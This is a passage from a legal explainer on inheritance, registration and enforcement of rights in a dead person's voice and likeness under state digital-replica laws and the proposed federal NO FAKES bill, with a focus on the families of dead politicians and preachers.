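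Justice Weltner thought the majority's decision threatened free speech. He agreed that the sellers' conduct was unconscionable and that the claimants deserved a remedy, but he would have based it on an old rule that people must hand over money they cannot in good conscience keep. He could not see how a plastic bust differed from the painted portrait of King that hung in the state Capitol as an expression of sentiment. He wondered whether a child who won $25 at a school art fair for a bust of King would owe the estate.

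His concern was borne out in 2016, when a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the retailer Target over goods bearing images of the civil rights activist Rosa Parks. Harvard Law School's *Eleventh Circuit rejects publicity rights claim for Rosa Parks* explains that the judges relied on the free-speech guarantee in Michigan's constitution. King's and Parks's representatives brought similar claims over goods sold without permission, and the outcome depended on which state's law applied.

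### How long the right lasts

Postmortem terms run from 10 to 100 years, according to MultiState. In the table below, the California and New York rows follow the current statutes, and the Georgia row follows the King ruling. Legislatures amend these laws often, so anyone relying on another row should check the statute in force when the voice or likeness was used.

| State | Term after death | Who is covered | Main conditions |
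|---|---|---|---|
| California | 70 years | People with commercial value at death or because of it, including those who died before 1985 | No damages for uses before registration |
| New York, death on or after 29 May 2021 | 40 years | People domiciled there, with commercial value at death or because of it | No claim over uses before registration |
| New York, earlier death | No right | Nobody | None |
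| Tennessee | 10 years, then as long as commercial use continues | Any individual | Two years without use after the first ten end the right |
| Indiana | 100 years | People with commercial value | The use must take place in Indiana |
| Georgia | No fixed term | Public figures; the King ruling left public officials aside | The use must be for financial gain |
| Texas | 50 years | People with commercial value at death or later | Owner must register to exercise the right in the first year |
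| Illinois | 50 years | Any individual who died after the law took effect in 1999 | The use must be commercial |
| Louisiana | 50 years | Individuals, under a 2022 law | The use must be commercial |
| Virginia | 20 years (see below) | Any person | Consent comes from the spouse or, if none, the next of kin |

Georgia's entry doesn't give a number of years because the justices never set one. The Digital Media Law Project's *Georgia Right of Publicity* found no later decision on when the right expires, if it ever does. A postmortem right can also exist without a statute. Minnesota's legislators withdrew a bill they had introduced after the musician Prince died, but a court still found that the right existed there, according to Fish & Richardson's *New York Passes Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*. For states not in the table, Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, an online guide, is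 a good place to start.

Legislators in several states tried to lengthen these terms in 2026. A Tennessee bill would have raised the initial term from 10 years to 100, but it died on 24 April, according to BillTrack50 (2026). A bill in the New Mexico Legislature proposed a 70-year right that would not depend on commercial exploitation.

It is unclear whether Virginia has extended its 20-year limit on the right after death. LegiList's *HB 581* (2026) records that the governor approved a bill to raise the limit to 100 years from 1 July 2026. The entry also mentions a reenactment clause, which in Virginia normally means that the legislature must pass the measure again before it takes effect. An heir should assume that the limit is still 20 years unless the final text of the act omits the clause.

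The New York State Senate's *S. 10493* (2026) would raise the term from 40 years to 70 and amend the 2020 act that contains the cut-off. The last step BillTrack50 recorded for it was a referral to committee on 15 May. An earlier bill, which BillTrack50 (2025) also tracks, would cover everyone until 70 years after death, which could give Monroe's successors a right until 2032 and Malcolm X's heirs one until 2035.

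A long term of protection suits authority figures better than a short one, because political parties go on using dead leaders for decades. An Indian party used C.N. Annadurai 56 years after his death. But a right that lasts that long will often belong to people who never met the person. Cohen (2023), in *Digital Purgatory and the Rights of the Dead*, suggests ending the right one generation after the death or after 75 years, whichever comes first. This limit would tie protection to people likely to remember the dead person, though courts would need a more precise definition of "generation."

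### Registration and continued use

In California and New York, an heir should register a claim with the secretary of state before anyone uses the dead person's voice or likeness without permission. The form asks for the dead person's name and date of death, the claimant's name and address, the basis of the claim and the rights claimed. In New York, an heir has no claim over uses that came before registration. California bars only damages for those uses, so a court could apparently still order an ongoing use to stop. Both states publish their registers online, so anyone seeking permission can search them. A missing entry doesn't prove that the right has no owner, because the heirs may not have registered.

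Tennessee's condition is harder on authority figures. After the first ten years, the right can last forever, but only while someone uses it commercially. Elvis Presley's successors can easily meet that condition, but the family of a preacher who would never have allowed his face on merchandise may lose the right because they respect his wishes. The Georgia justices thought a similar result unfair. Sales of his recorded sermons might count as use, so it would help the family to keep dated records of them.

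Estate tax can also push families to commercialise a dead relative's identity. Rothman points out that the tax values the identity at its most profitable use, even if the heirs would prefer not to sell. She suggests that California let families decline to commercialise the dead, or exclude the right from the taxable estate.

### Who inherits, and what happens when heirs disagree

The right belongs first to anyone who received it by contract, trust or will. In California and New York, a will can pass on the right without mentioning it, through a clause leaving the rest of the estate to someone. If a television preacher signed his likeness over to his ministry during his lifetime, the ministry may hold the right instead of his children. California also lets a record company that had an exclusive contract with a professional musician bring the claim, but it has no equivalent rule for publishers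 of sermons or speeches.

States differ on who inherits the right when there is no will or contract. California gives half to the surviving spouse and half to the children, and grandchildren take the share of a parent who has died. If there is no spouse, the descendants take everything, and if there are no descendants, the spouse does. If there are none of these relatives, the right goes to the dead person's parents. Siblings do not inherit under California's rules. New York follows its ordinary rules for people who die without a will, which can include siblings and their children. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5886* (2025) takes the same approach.

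This difference could matter a great deal for Catholic clergy. If a bishop domiciled in California outlives his parents and dies without transferring his right by will or contract, the right ends, even if he has living sisters. If he were domiciled in New York, his sisters could inherit it.

When heirs disagree, California lets those who together own more than half the right exercise it on behalf of everyone, while New York requires at least 51%. Suppose a Californian politician leaves a widow and three children. The widow owns half and each child owns a sixth, so she cannot license a replica alone, and the three children cannot do it without her. She and any one child can act together because they own two thirds. If no child sides with her, nobody can give valid consent under the statute or sue over an unauthorised replica.

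Heirs in the minority have little power once a majority agrees. In New York, the majority must act in good faith and account to the other heirs for their share. But neither statute gives the minority a veto, so a son who finds a replica of his father blasphemous may get only a share of the fee.

When there is no will, no contract and no qualifying relative, the right ends in both states and does not pass to the government or the person's church. If heirs exist but nobody can find them, the right continues and a claimant may appear later. In New York, the registration rule protects a film-maker from claims over uses that took place before the claimant registered.

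### When the guardian of a legacy owns no right

To hold the right to a dead leader's voice or likeness, a church, party or foundation needs a will, a contract from the leader's lifetime, or an agreement with the heirs who control the right. Having the archive, the lawyers and the strongest feelings about the leader's words is not enough. Even a foundation run by the family may lack such a document or agreement. *About that Dodge Super Bowl Ad* (Sunderji, 2018) describes a truck commercial, shown during the 2018 Super Bowl, that used a recording of Martin Luther King Jr. preaching and that many viewers thought betrayed his message. The King Center replied that it was not responsible for approving such uses. A separate company handles the estate's licensing.

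In the 1982 case, the Center avoided this difficulty because King's widow sued alongside it on behalf of the estate. An organisation without a right of its own should ask the heirs for a written assignment or licence before a dispute begins. California and New York both allow a licensee to register, but the heirs who sign must together own enough of the right.

Rothman would forbid transfers to unrelated third parties. Unless legislators made an exception, that rule might stop a childless priest from leaving the right to his voice to his religious order. Under present law he can do so with one sentence in his will. If he dies without including that sentence and the right ends, his relatives cannot revive it by signing an assignment, and the order will have to rely on other laws or a platform's rules.

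## Deciding whether a replica breaks a state digital-replica law

A right holder still has to show that a particular replica breaks the law. Most state right-of-publicity statutes make that fairly easy for an advertisement and almost impossible for a film, song or speech. California, Tennessee and New York have gone further. California's AB 1836, enacted in September 2024, added a digital-replica provision to the state's postmortem statute, section 3344.1 of the Civil Code. Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect on 1 July 2024, and New York amended section 50-f of its Civil Rights Law on 11 December 2025. The three laws differ considerably in how they treat replicas of dead senators and preachers.

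### Whether the file counts as a replica

California's enacted definition of a digital replica is almost identical to the new one in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025). A digital replica is a computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as someone's voice or visual likeness. The person either never gave the performance or gave one whose "fundamental character" somebody has materially altered. A recording of a real Senate speech would qualify if someone changed the lip movements and reversed the conclusion, but not if they only removed the tape hiss.

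Neither definition requires a right holder to prove that anyone mistook the replica for the real person, and a caption reading "made with AI" does not take a video outside either one. An earlier version of AB 1836 covered only simulations that a layperson could not readily tell from the real voice or face, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) points out that New York has removed its test of whether a reasonable observer would think the performance was real.

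Both definitions exclude sampling, remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has authorised, so a record label can keep remixing a dead singer's albums. The exclusion might also help a broadcaster that owns forty years of a preacher's sermons and splices real phrases from them into a sermon he never gave. The broadcaster can argue that it has only sampled its own recordings. His heirs can answer that it has changed the character of what he said, and it is unclear from the wording who is right.

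It is also unclear who has to recognise the voice. Almost anyone can identify a famous singer's voice, but perhaps only the congregation can identify a local minister's. The minister's heirs would benefit from collecting statements from people who knew his voice.

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, defines "voice" but not "replica". A voice is a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the actual voice or a simulation, and the simulation need not involve a computer. Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025) reports that Cash's estate relied on the act when it sued Coca-Cola over an advertisement for which an agency had allegedly hired a Cash tribute singer. The replica provisions in California and New York would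 not cover a human mimic. Because the Tennessee act also covers genuine recordings, a complainant there may not have to prove how someone made a clip.

### Whether the law covers a senator or a preacher

California gives the replica right to the heirs of any deceased personality, so the heirs of a senator whose voice had commercial value at death have the same right as a singer's heirs. The bill as introduced covered only replicas related to the work the person had performed while alive. Rothman wondered whether a singer's heirs would have a claim over a simulation of the singer painting. A senator's heirs would have had to argue that a speech was performed work. The enacted text dropped the condition, although the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had justified the bill by the need to protect performers and artists.

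New York has treated deceased personalities and deceased performers as separate classes since it created its postmortem right. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), the original law let the heirs of a deceased personality sue over commercial uses, but only the heirs of a deceased performer could sue over a digital replica itself. The 2025 amendment widened the replica right considerably but still limited it to performers, meaning people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument "for gain or livelihood".

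A preacher who earned money from gospel albums probably qualifies as a performer, but one who sang only with an unpaid choir does not. Preaching and making speeches are not on the list, even when the delivery is theatrical. A film actor who left the screen for politics decades before dying is a harder case. The text requires that the person "was regularly engaged" in performing but does not specify when, so the heirs could at least argue that the actor qualifies.

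For every other senator and preacher, only the New York statute's rule on commercial uses applies. Heirs could invoke it to stop someone from using a dead senator's cloned voice to sell gold coins. But the rule exempts works of "political, public interest, educational or newsworthy value", and invented sermons sold as downloads would have a fair chance of qualifying. It also mentions soliciting purchases but not donations, so a fake appeal for gifts to a ministry may fall outside it.

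The two classes may also differ on registration. LexBlog noted that the original law neither offered nor required registration for a performer's replica. But the amendment now defines a performer as a type of deceased personality, so a performer's heirs would be prudent to register.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives "every individual", regardless of profession or fame, a property right in the use of his or her name, photograph, voice and likeness "in any medium in any manner". Because the right is property, heirs do not have to show that a replica distressed them. *Tennessee*, a page of Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, finds no requirement that the dead person was a celebrity or ever traded on his or her identity. An obscure minister has the same right as Dolly Parton, whose death ABC News' *Dolly Parton, country music legend and cultural icon, dead at 80* (2026) reported in August.

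The act also lists fundraising and soliciting donations alongside advertising, which matters more to a preacher's family than to a singer's. It also makes the right easier to keep after the first ten years. Selling a recording that readily identifies the person counts as commercial use, so the family can keep the right by selling his old sermons, without putting his face on merchandise.

Replica laws in other states need checking on the same points. Illinois passed one in 2024. Louisiana passed its law in 2022 and named it after Allen Toussaint, a dead musician whose relatives had objected to T-shirts and beer-can holders bearing his image. Sheffner points out that the law's replica clause covers only the living, so heirs have only the state's ordinary right over commercial uses. An heir who reads that a state has passed a deepfake law can start by checking its text for the words "deceased"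 and "performer".

### Which uses need permission

California's statute exempts films, books, songs and broadcasts. The legislature rewrote that exemption in 1999, after a federal appeals court held that the law did not stop a company from using Fred Astaire's image in an instructional dance video. AB 1836 overrides the exemption for replicas, so anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a replica in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording now needs prior consent, unless an exception applies. New York's replica right for performers used to cover only live musical performances and fictional roles in scripted works. It now covers live musical performances and any audiovisual work or sound recording.

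The table shows whether a maker needs the right holder's consent when the dead person's identity had commercial value at death and the right still exists.

| Use of the replica | California | New York, performer | New York, anyone else | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for a product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded appeal for donations | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
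| Fictional role in a film | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless the First Amendment protects it |
| Invented speech or sermon posted as genuine | Usually | Unclear | No | Yes, unless the First Amendment protects it |
| Election campaign message | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes, unless the First Amendment protects it |
| Satire | No | No | No | No, if the First Amendment protects it |

The campaign row is the most important one for a politician's family. Both California and New York exempt the use of a voice or likeness in connection with "any political campaign". In California, the campaign has the better argument that this exemption covers replicas, because it applies to every use for which the main subdivision requires consent, and the replica provision is in that subdivision. An heir could argue that the exemption does not apply because it predates AB 1836, which gave the replica provision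 its own list of exceptions and left campaigns off it. In New York, a performer's heirs could point out that the statute elsewhere names digital replicas separately from voices and likenesses, but this also seems a weak basis for a lawsuit.

A party in California could therefore do roughly what Golkar did with Suharto, and the dead person's family would probably have no claim under this statute. The exemption does not define a political campaign, so a video for a party's anniversary, made when no election is near, might not be covered. Tennessee has no exemption specifically for campaigns, so a party there would have to rely on the exemptions for comment or public affairs. Separate state election laws may also restrict the same video.

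California's replica provision does not cover a single still picture, such as an AI-made photograph of a dead pope, because the state defines an audiovisual work as "a series of related images". New York's list of covered works also leaves out still pictures. But a picture used to sell something can break the older rules on merchandise and advertising, and Tennessee's act applies in any medium.

A defendant in California could also rely on an older sentence in the statute, which limits liability to uses on goods or services, or in advertising or selling them. Legislators left that sentence in place when they added the replica provision, so someone who posted a fake sermon for free could claim that it protects him. A judge may well reject this argument, because under it the replica provision would apply to very little, but an heir's lawyer should prepare an answer.

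### Knowledge, sharing and cloning tools

California's replica provision has no knowledge requirement, so a church that plays a cloned sermon because it honestly believes the family approved could still be liable. Technology trade groups objected to this breadth in CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024) and asked legislators to consider the different roles of an AI system's developer, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it. The enacted provision does not distinguish among these roles.

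In New York, a person is liable only if they knew both that the performance was a digital replica and that the right holder had not authorised it. Tennessee also requires knowledge that the use was unauthorised. In both states, a right holder should write to whoever is sharing the replica and attach proof of ownership. A radio host who has received such a letter cannot easily claim to have thought afterwards that the recording was genuine.

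New York adds a rule for services that display or sell visual and audiovisual works. A service loses its protection if the successor to a performer's replica rights sends a good-faith notice and the service does not remove the work as soon as is "technically and practically feasible". A senator's widow cannot use this rule unless the senator was also a performer.

Only Tennessee's law also covers the tools used to make replicas. A person can be liable for making available an algorithm, software or service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that nobody has authorised it. A downloadable model trained on one dead preacher and advertised as his voice fits this description well. A general service that clones whatever recording a customer uploads fits much less well, because it isn't built around one person.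 Rothman (2024), in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk*, worries that the clause could still apply to journalists and ordinary people using online tools.

Elvis Presley's successors are testing Tennessee's ELVIS Act against a general tool, the AI music generator Suno. They sued Suno in a federal court in California on 6 November 2026, and their evidence includes nearly 50 recordings, according to Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*. They want damages and an order to destroy unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. The complaint, as reported by So (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*, describes the voice on the recordings as "readily identifiable", a phrase from the act. Suno says it does not allow prompts naming specific artists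 and screens uploads for misuse.

Suno can produce songs in many voices, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show that imitating one singer is its primary purpose. The clause on making a voice available to the public has no purpose requirement, but it does require knowledge, and Suno's remarks about prompts and screening look like the start of a defence on that point.

Suno may also argue preemption, meaning that federal law displaces state law. According to Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, several courts have held that federal copyright law displaces Tennessee's right of publicity when the claim rests on the use of copyrighted works, and the Presley plaintiffs are also suing for copyright infringement. Preemption is probably less of a risk for a preacher's family complaining about words he never spoke, because no existing recording contains them.

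### Exceptions for news, history and satire

All three states exempt news and public affairs, as well as comment, criticism, satire and parody, though Tennessee attaches a condition. These exceptions apply to everyone, but they leave an authority figure's family with much less protection than a singer's. A clone of a dead singer performing a new love song fits none of them, while a clone of a dead senator talking about immigration may fit several. The maker will say it is comment on public affairs, even if the senator held the opposite view.

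California's exception for history is more demanding. It allows a replica to portray the person in a documentary, a history or a biography, even a partly fictionalised one. To defeat the exception, a complainant has to prove that the maker meant people to take the work for a genuine recording of the person, and that people did. A caption such as "newly discovered tape" helps prove the intent, and replies from viewers who believed it help prove that they were misled. A documentary like the one with Anthony Bourdain's undisclosed synthetic voice could have trouble qualifying for the exception.

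Until December 2025, a replica broke New York's digital-replica law only if its use was likely to make the public think that the right holder had authorised it. A film-maker could avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and in any advertisement showing the replica. The amendment removed both the condition and the disclaimer defence. MSK's *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025) concludes that a claimant now has to show only that the replica was unauthorised, though the claimant must also satisfy the knowledge requirement. *New York*, another page of Rothman’s Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, observes that without the old condition, the law gives creative uses less latitude and estates more control.

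New York's exceptions remain broad, covering works of political or newsworthy value, documentaries and docudramas, and "a representation of a deceased performer" as himself or herself. Bigman notes in *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment* that California has no equally broad exception for people portrayed as themselves, and that New York has no counterpart to California's limit on false impressions. Read literally, New York's exception could protect a fabricated interview with a dead singer even if the public believed it was real. The estate's best reply is that the amended statute allows only "some degree of fictionalization", where the earlier version allowed any degree, and that an entirely invented interview exceeds that. The exception for self-portrayal does not extend to live music, so it would not protect a hologram concert.

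Tennessee's exceptions resemble California's, but they apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". A satirist in Tennessee must therefore show both that the work is satire and that the First Amendment protects the use. Rothman says this condition claws back the exceptions, and expects their scope to stay unclear for a long time. California's AB 1836 contained the same phrase, but the bill's author agreed to remove it after the Motion Picture Association complained that it cancelled the benefit of the exceptions.

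### What a successful claim is worth

A dead singer's estate can base its damages claim on the licence fee it would have charged. A senator's family may never have charged anyone, so they might recover only statutory damages, a sum fixed by law. California sets these at $10,000 for a replica, or the actual damages if they are greater. Its minimum for unauthorised merchandise and advertising is $750. New York's minimum is $2,000 for either type of claim, but a court can add the defendant's profits and punitive damages.

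California's statute also entitles the winning side to its lawyers' fees. This helps a family with a strong case, but a family that sues a documentary-maker and loses may have to pay the documentary-maker's fees. In Tennessee a violation is also a crime, a Class A misdemeanour punishable by up to eleven months and twenty-nine days in jail, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Prosecutors decide whether to bring such a case, so an heir cannot count on a prosecution.

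### How the First Amendment limits these laws

American courts give films, songs, books and journalism full First Amendment protection, even when they are sold for profit. Speech that only proposes a sale gets less protection. For decades this distinction kept the right of publicity from conflicting with the First Amendment, because the right mostly concerned advertising and merchandise. Replica laws are deliberately written to cover expressive works too.

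The estates' best precedent is the 1977 human cannonball case, in which a television station broadcast a performer's entire act. The Supreme Court let him sue, and noted that he was not trying to stop the broadcast: "he simply wants to be paid for it." Estates argue that a replica also takes the performance itself. A film with a cloned actor or an album with a cloned singer competes with the real work, and Bauer-Kahan warned of "the endless recycling" of dead artists. Fowler (2025) calls the ELVIS Act a gold standard and recommends that a federal law incorporate its protections.

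California's main test comes from *Comedy III*, a 2001 ruling about an artist who sold prints and T-shirts bearing his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act whose members had died. The state's supreme court held that the First Amendment does not protect a depiction that does little more than take the celebrity's economic value. To be protected, the work must be "sufficiently transformative", meaning that the artist has added enough expression of his own. The artist lost because his drawing, though skilled, was a literal likeness. The court also recognised that celebrities "take on public meaning" and that the right of publicity does not shield them from caricature, parody or satire.

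This test is awkward to apply to replicas, which aim to be literal. In 2011 a California appeals court let the rock band No Doubt pursue a claim over a video game whose avatars closely copied its members. A judge could treat a cloned singer the same way. A cloned senator is a harder case. The face and voice are literal copies, but the words may be the maker's own original political argument, and the senator's face may have little economic value to take.

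Speech advocates rely more on *de Havilland v. FX*, which a California appeals court decided in 2018. The actress Olivia de Havilland, who was still alive, sued over her portrayal in a television docudrama. The trial judge let her claim proceed, but the appeals court reversed because the First Amendment protected the programme. A federal appeals court had already rejected a similar claim by a soldier who said that the film *The Hurt Locker* portrayed him. Estates answer that an actor played de Havilland, and nobody could have mistaken the result for a recording of her. That difference is real, but it helps an estate only if the replica passes for a recording.

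Sheffner argues that replica laws regulate the content of speech and are therefore "presumptively unconstitutional", so the state has to justify them. He also stresses the burden of defending a lawsuit, even successfully. The New York courts took eight years to reject a convicted murderer's claim over a television film, and at one stage a judge barred the broadcast. A small film-maker who receives a letter from an estate may cut the scene rather than risk a similar lawsuit.

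Outcomes are even less predictable in Tennessee. The federal appeals court that covers the state has used a version of the *Comedy III* test. When Rosa Parks sued over a hip-hop song named after her, it also asked whether the use of a celebrity's name in a work's title was "wholly unrelated" to the content. According to Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, two 2023 Supreme Court decisions, on copyright and trademarks, have cast doubt on both approaches. Post and Rothman describe the constitutional interests at stake but offer no "mechanical algorithm" for deciding cases. Bigman thinks the exceptions are probably enough to save the statutes as a whole, and expects courts to work out their limits case by case.

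New York's amendment could also face a federal challenge. On the day the governor signed it, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) notes that the administration may decide rights in a person's name and likeness fall outside the order.

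Estates have a good argument when a replica replaces work that the performer could have sold. The argument is much weaker for a preacher or a senator. The Supreme Court described the cannonball performer's right as "having little to do with protecting feelings or reputation", but a politician's family usually wants to protect those interests, and often wants the video removed rather than a fee. A better justification in such cases is to keep the public from mistaking an invented speech for a real one. California's limit on false impressions comes closest to addressing that concern, but it applies only to the exception for historical and biographical works. New York has deleted its deception requirement, which makes an estate's case easier to prove but could make the law harder to defend against someone who openly used a replica to make a political point.

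## What the federal NO FAKES bill would add

Under state law, a family's claim can fail because the dead person lived in the wrong state, died too early or never performed for a living. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill pending in Congress, would create a federal right that does not depend on residence or profession, so a senator's widow in New York would have the same claim as a singer's widow. The bill defines an individual as "a human being, living or dead" and would give each one a property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness.

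Nobody can sue under the bill, S. 4591, yet, but some heirs have reason to read it now because their rights may depend on what they were already selling when it becomes law. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill before reporting it on 24 June 2026, and the official document prints the rejected text first and the replacement second. Summaries from May, such as Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), describe the rejected text.

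### Who would hold the right

The bill's definition of a digital replica closely follows those in California and New York, but it would also cover single images, such as an AI-made photograph of a dead pope, which California's replica provision does not cover. Like those two states' laws, and unlike Tennessee's, it leaves out human mimics.

The bill would not require heirs to show that the voice had commercial value or that the dead person ever made money from it. The Georgia Supreme Court reached the same result for Martin Luther King Jr. in 1982. *A Right to Be Left Dead* instead recommends a narrow right for people who commercially exploited their identities while alive. That would protect a film star's estate but not the estates of most preachers and legislators.

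The federal right would pass by will or, if there is no will, under state rules for inheriting personal property. If a childless Californian bishop's parents were dead, his sisters could inherit the federal right, although they cannot inherit his state one. People could license the federal right during their lifetimes but not transfer it, so a television preacher who wanted his ministry to own it would have to leave it to the ministry in his will.

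The bill has no rule for heirs who disagree. California and New York require the agreement of people who own more than half the right, but the federal text refers only to authorisation by "the applicable right holder". If three children inherit a senator's voice, one might claim the right to license it alone. Gilden and Subotnik, in *Digital Replica Rights and Postmortem Policy Levers*, list this among the bill's unresolved problems. Naming one decision-maker in a will could prevent the dispute.

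The bill's definition of an individual does not mention citizenship. Ginsburg and Austin (2025) examined the previous year's version in *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective* and concluded that foreigners well known in the United States could apparently sue over replicas made and distributed there. The bill contains no obstacle like the one English law posed to the estate of Diana, Princess of Wales, in California.

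Only right holders, parents of minors, and record companies with exclusive contracts could sue under the bill. A company that distributes a dead preacher's sermons would have no claim like the record companies' unless the heirs gave it one. Voters or congregations deceived by a replica would have no claim either. Ginsburg and Austin complain that the bill scarcely addresses the public's interest in knowing what is real, and the 2026 rewrite has not changed that.

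### Ten years, then renewal every five

The right would last for ten years after death. The right holder could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, which would take twelve renewals. For each renewal, during the last two years of the current term, the right holder would have to make "active and authorized public use" of the voice or likeness in commerce and file a sworn notice with the Copyright Office. Unless the right holder does both, the right would end, and the bill provides no way to revive it.

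Charlie Kirk died in September 2025, so his heirs' first term would run until September 2035. To renew it, they would need to show use and file their notice between September 2033 and September 2035. The Copyright Office would publish a directory of registrations, but registration would be voluntary during the first ten years, so a film-maker who found no entry for Kirk in 2030 could not conclude that his voice was free to use.

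The commerce condition has drawn the most criticism from scholars who study rights after death. Rothman (2025) objected in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control* that the bill gave about seventy years of protection to families who commercialise the dead and only ten to families who do not, and saw "no justification for this preference". Gilden and Subotnik add that the bill has no clear way to opt out. They give the example of Robin Williams, whose wishes the bill would disregard.

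The committee's rewrite addresses part of this criticism. Under a new clause, the "commercial availability" of any sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person is readily identifiable counts as active and authorised use. Williams's films are still on sale, so whoever holds his rights could apparently keep renewing those rights without licensing a replica. A singer's heirs could do the same with old albums.

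The clause gives much less protection to a leader whose speeches or sermons are available for free. A church may give away its founder's sermons, and a senator's speeches may survive only in public archives and old news broadcasts. Free copies are hard to describe as commercially available. The family would lose the federal right ten years after the death, and a party could use the voice without breaking this law. State law might still protect the voice, depending on where the person had lived.

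Offering a single album of speeches for sale in the right two years would seem to satisfy the clause, so the condition may do more harm to families who have never heard of it than to families who dislike commerce. But a family that objects to selling a preacher's words at all would still have to choose between that principle and control of his voice.

It would be safer for the family, rather than a broadcaster, to sell the album. The new clause does not specify who must sell the recording, so a broadcaster's sales might count. But the renewal notice must state, under penalty of perjury, that "the right holder has engaged in" the use. The committee did not change that wording to fit the new clause, and an heir would be rash to swear to it based on someone else's sales.

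### People who died more than ten years ago

As introduced in May, the bill, read literally, would have given the heirs of people who died long ago a right that had already expired. It covered people who died before its enactment and gave the right to their heirs. But the right lasted only ten years unless someone renewed it, and the first renewal had to be made in the ninth or tenth year after death. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so his heirs would have needed to renew in the late 1970s, when neither the law nor a register for renewals existed.

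The rewritten bill adds a one-time chance to register. If the person died at least ten years before enactment, the right holder could file a notice up to 90 days after the law takes effect. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, so heirs would have about nine months from enactment to find out about the rule and comply. If the person died between eight and ten years before enactment, the right holder could file either kind of notice.

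To use this window, the heirs would have to show authorised public use during the two years before enactment. Putting a record on sale after the bill became law would not qualify them. Heirs who think they may need the window can prepare by making sure at least one recording is on sale now and keeping dated proof, such as invoices and screenshots of the listing.

The 70-year limit would still apply, so King's heirs could keep the right until 2038 at the latest, and the successors of Franklin Roosevelt, who died in 1945, would get nothing. The heirs of New Yorkers who died before the state's 2021 cut-off could benefit most. If recordings of Malcolm X's speeches were on sale during the two years before enactment, his heirs could get a federal right lasting until 2035. Marilyn Monroe's successors could have one until 2032.

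The bill is unclear about when the first renewed term would end for these people. If five-year periods run from the date of death, King's heirs would have to renew again by April 2028. If they run from registration, the heirs would have longer. The bill lets the head of the Copyright Office resolve ambiguities in the registration rules, but until that happens, the earlier date is the safer deadline.

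### Which replicas would need permission

The bill would make it unlawful to distribute, display or otherwise make available to the public a replica that the right holder has not authorised. Making one and keeping it private would be lawful. A person or organisation other than an online service would be liable only if they knew that the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. They would also avoid liability if they removed the material as soon as feasible after learning that it was unauthorised.

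A church that played a cloned sermon, honestly believing that the family had approved it, could be liable in California but not under this bill. The churches that played Kirk's cloned voice knew that AI had made it. If nobody had authorised the clip, a claimant would still have to prove that the pastors knew it was unauthorised or had avoided asking. A prompt letter telling the church that the clip was unauthorised would establish that knowledge for any later use.

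The bill would also cover tools designed or advertised to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, such as a downloadable model of one dead preacher's voice. It would not cover general voice-cloning services, even when customers misuse them, so it would give Elvis Presley's successors less legal protection against the music generator Suno than Tennessee's law might.

Five exclusions protect speech:

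- news, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is its subject or is materially relevant to it;
- documentaries and historical or biographical works that portray the person as himself or herself, unless they give the false impression of being authentic;
- "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", if the use is consistent with the public interest;
- fleeting or negligible uses;
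- advertisements for any of these, if the replica is relevant to the work advertised.

Bigman points out that the conditions on news and commentary make the federal exceptions narrower than California's. The documentary exclusion is also narrower, because a documentary loses protection under the federal bill if it creates a false impression, whereas California also requires intent. The director of the Bourdain documentary would have trouble under the federal version whatever he had intended.

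Labelling a replica as AI-made or unauthorised would not be a defence, and would make no difference if the replica fits none of the exclusions. A clear label could still matter for a documentary, because viewers who read it are less likely to mistake the film for a genuine recording.

For politicians' families, the most important difference is that the federal bill, unlike the California and New York statutes, does not exempt political campaigns. If an American party copied Golkar's video of Suharto and had a dead president ask people to vote for its candidates, the president's heirs could sue. The party might defend the video as commentary, but commentary usually means saying something about a subject, and Golkar used Suharto as a spokesman. The First Amendment itself would be a better defence.

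Separate exclusions cover nonprofit libraries and archives that are open to the public and meet other conditions, as well as accredited nonprofit schools acting without any commercial purpose. A privately run presidential library might therefore be able to show visitors a talking replica of its president even if his children objected. A seminary might be able to do the same with a dead theologian in a free lecture.

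### Notices, counter-notices and later copies

Most families want the video taken down, and the bill would give them a way to request that. Section 230, the federal law that usually protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, does not apply to intellectual property claims, and the bill would classify the new right as intellectual property. To be protected from liability, a platform would have to follow the bill's notice and takedown rules.

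The right holder or an authorised representative would send a signed notice to the platform's registered agent. The notice would have to identify the dead person and the material, give enough information to find the material, and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that none of the speech exclusions applies. The platform would then have to remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", though the bill does not set a number of hours.

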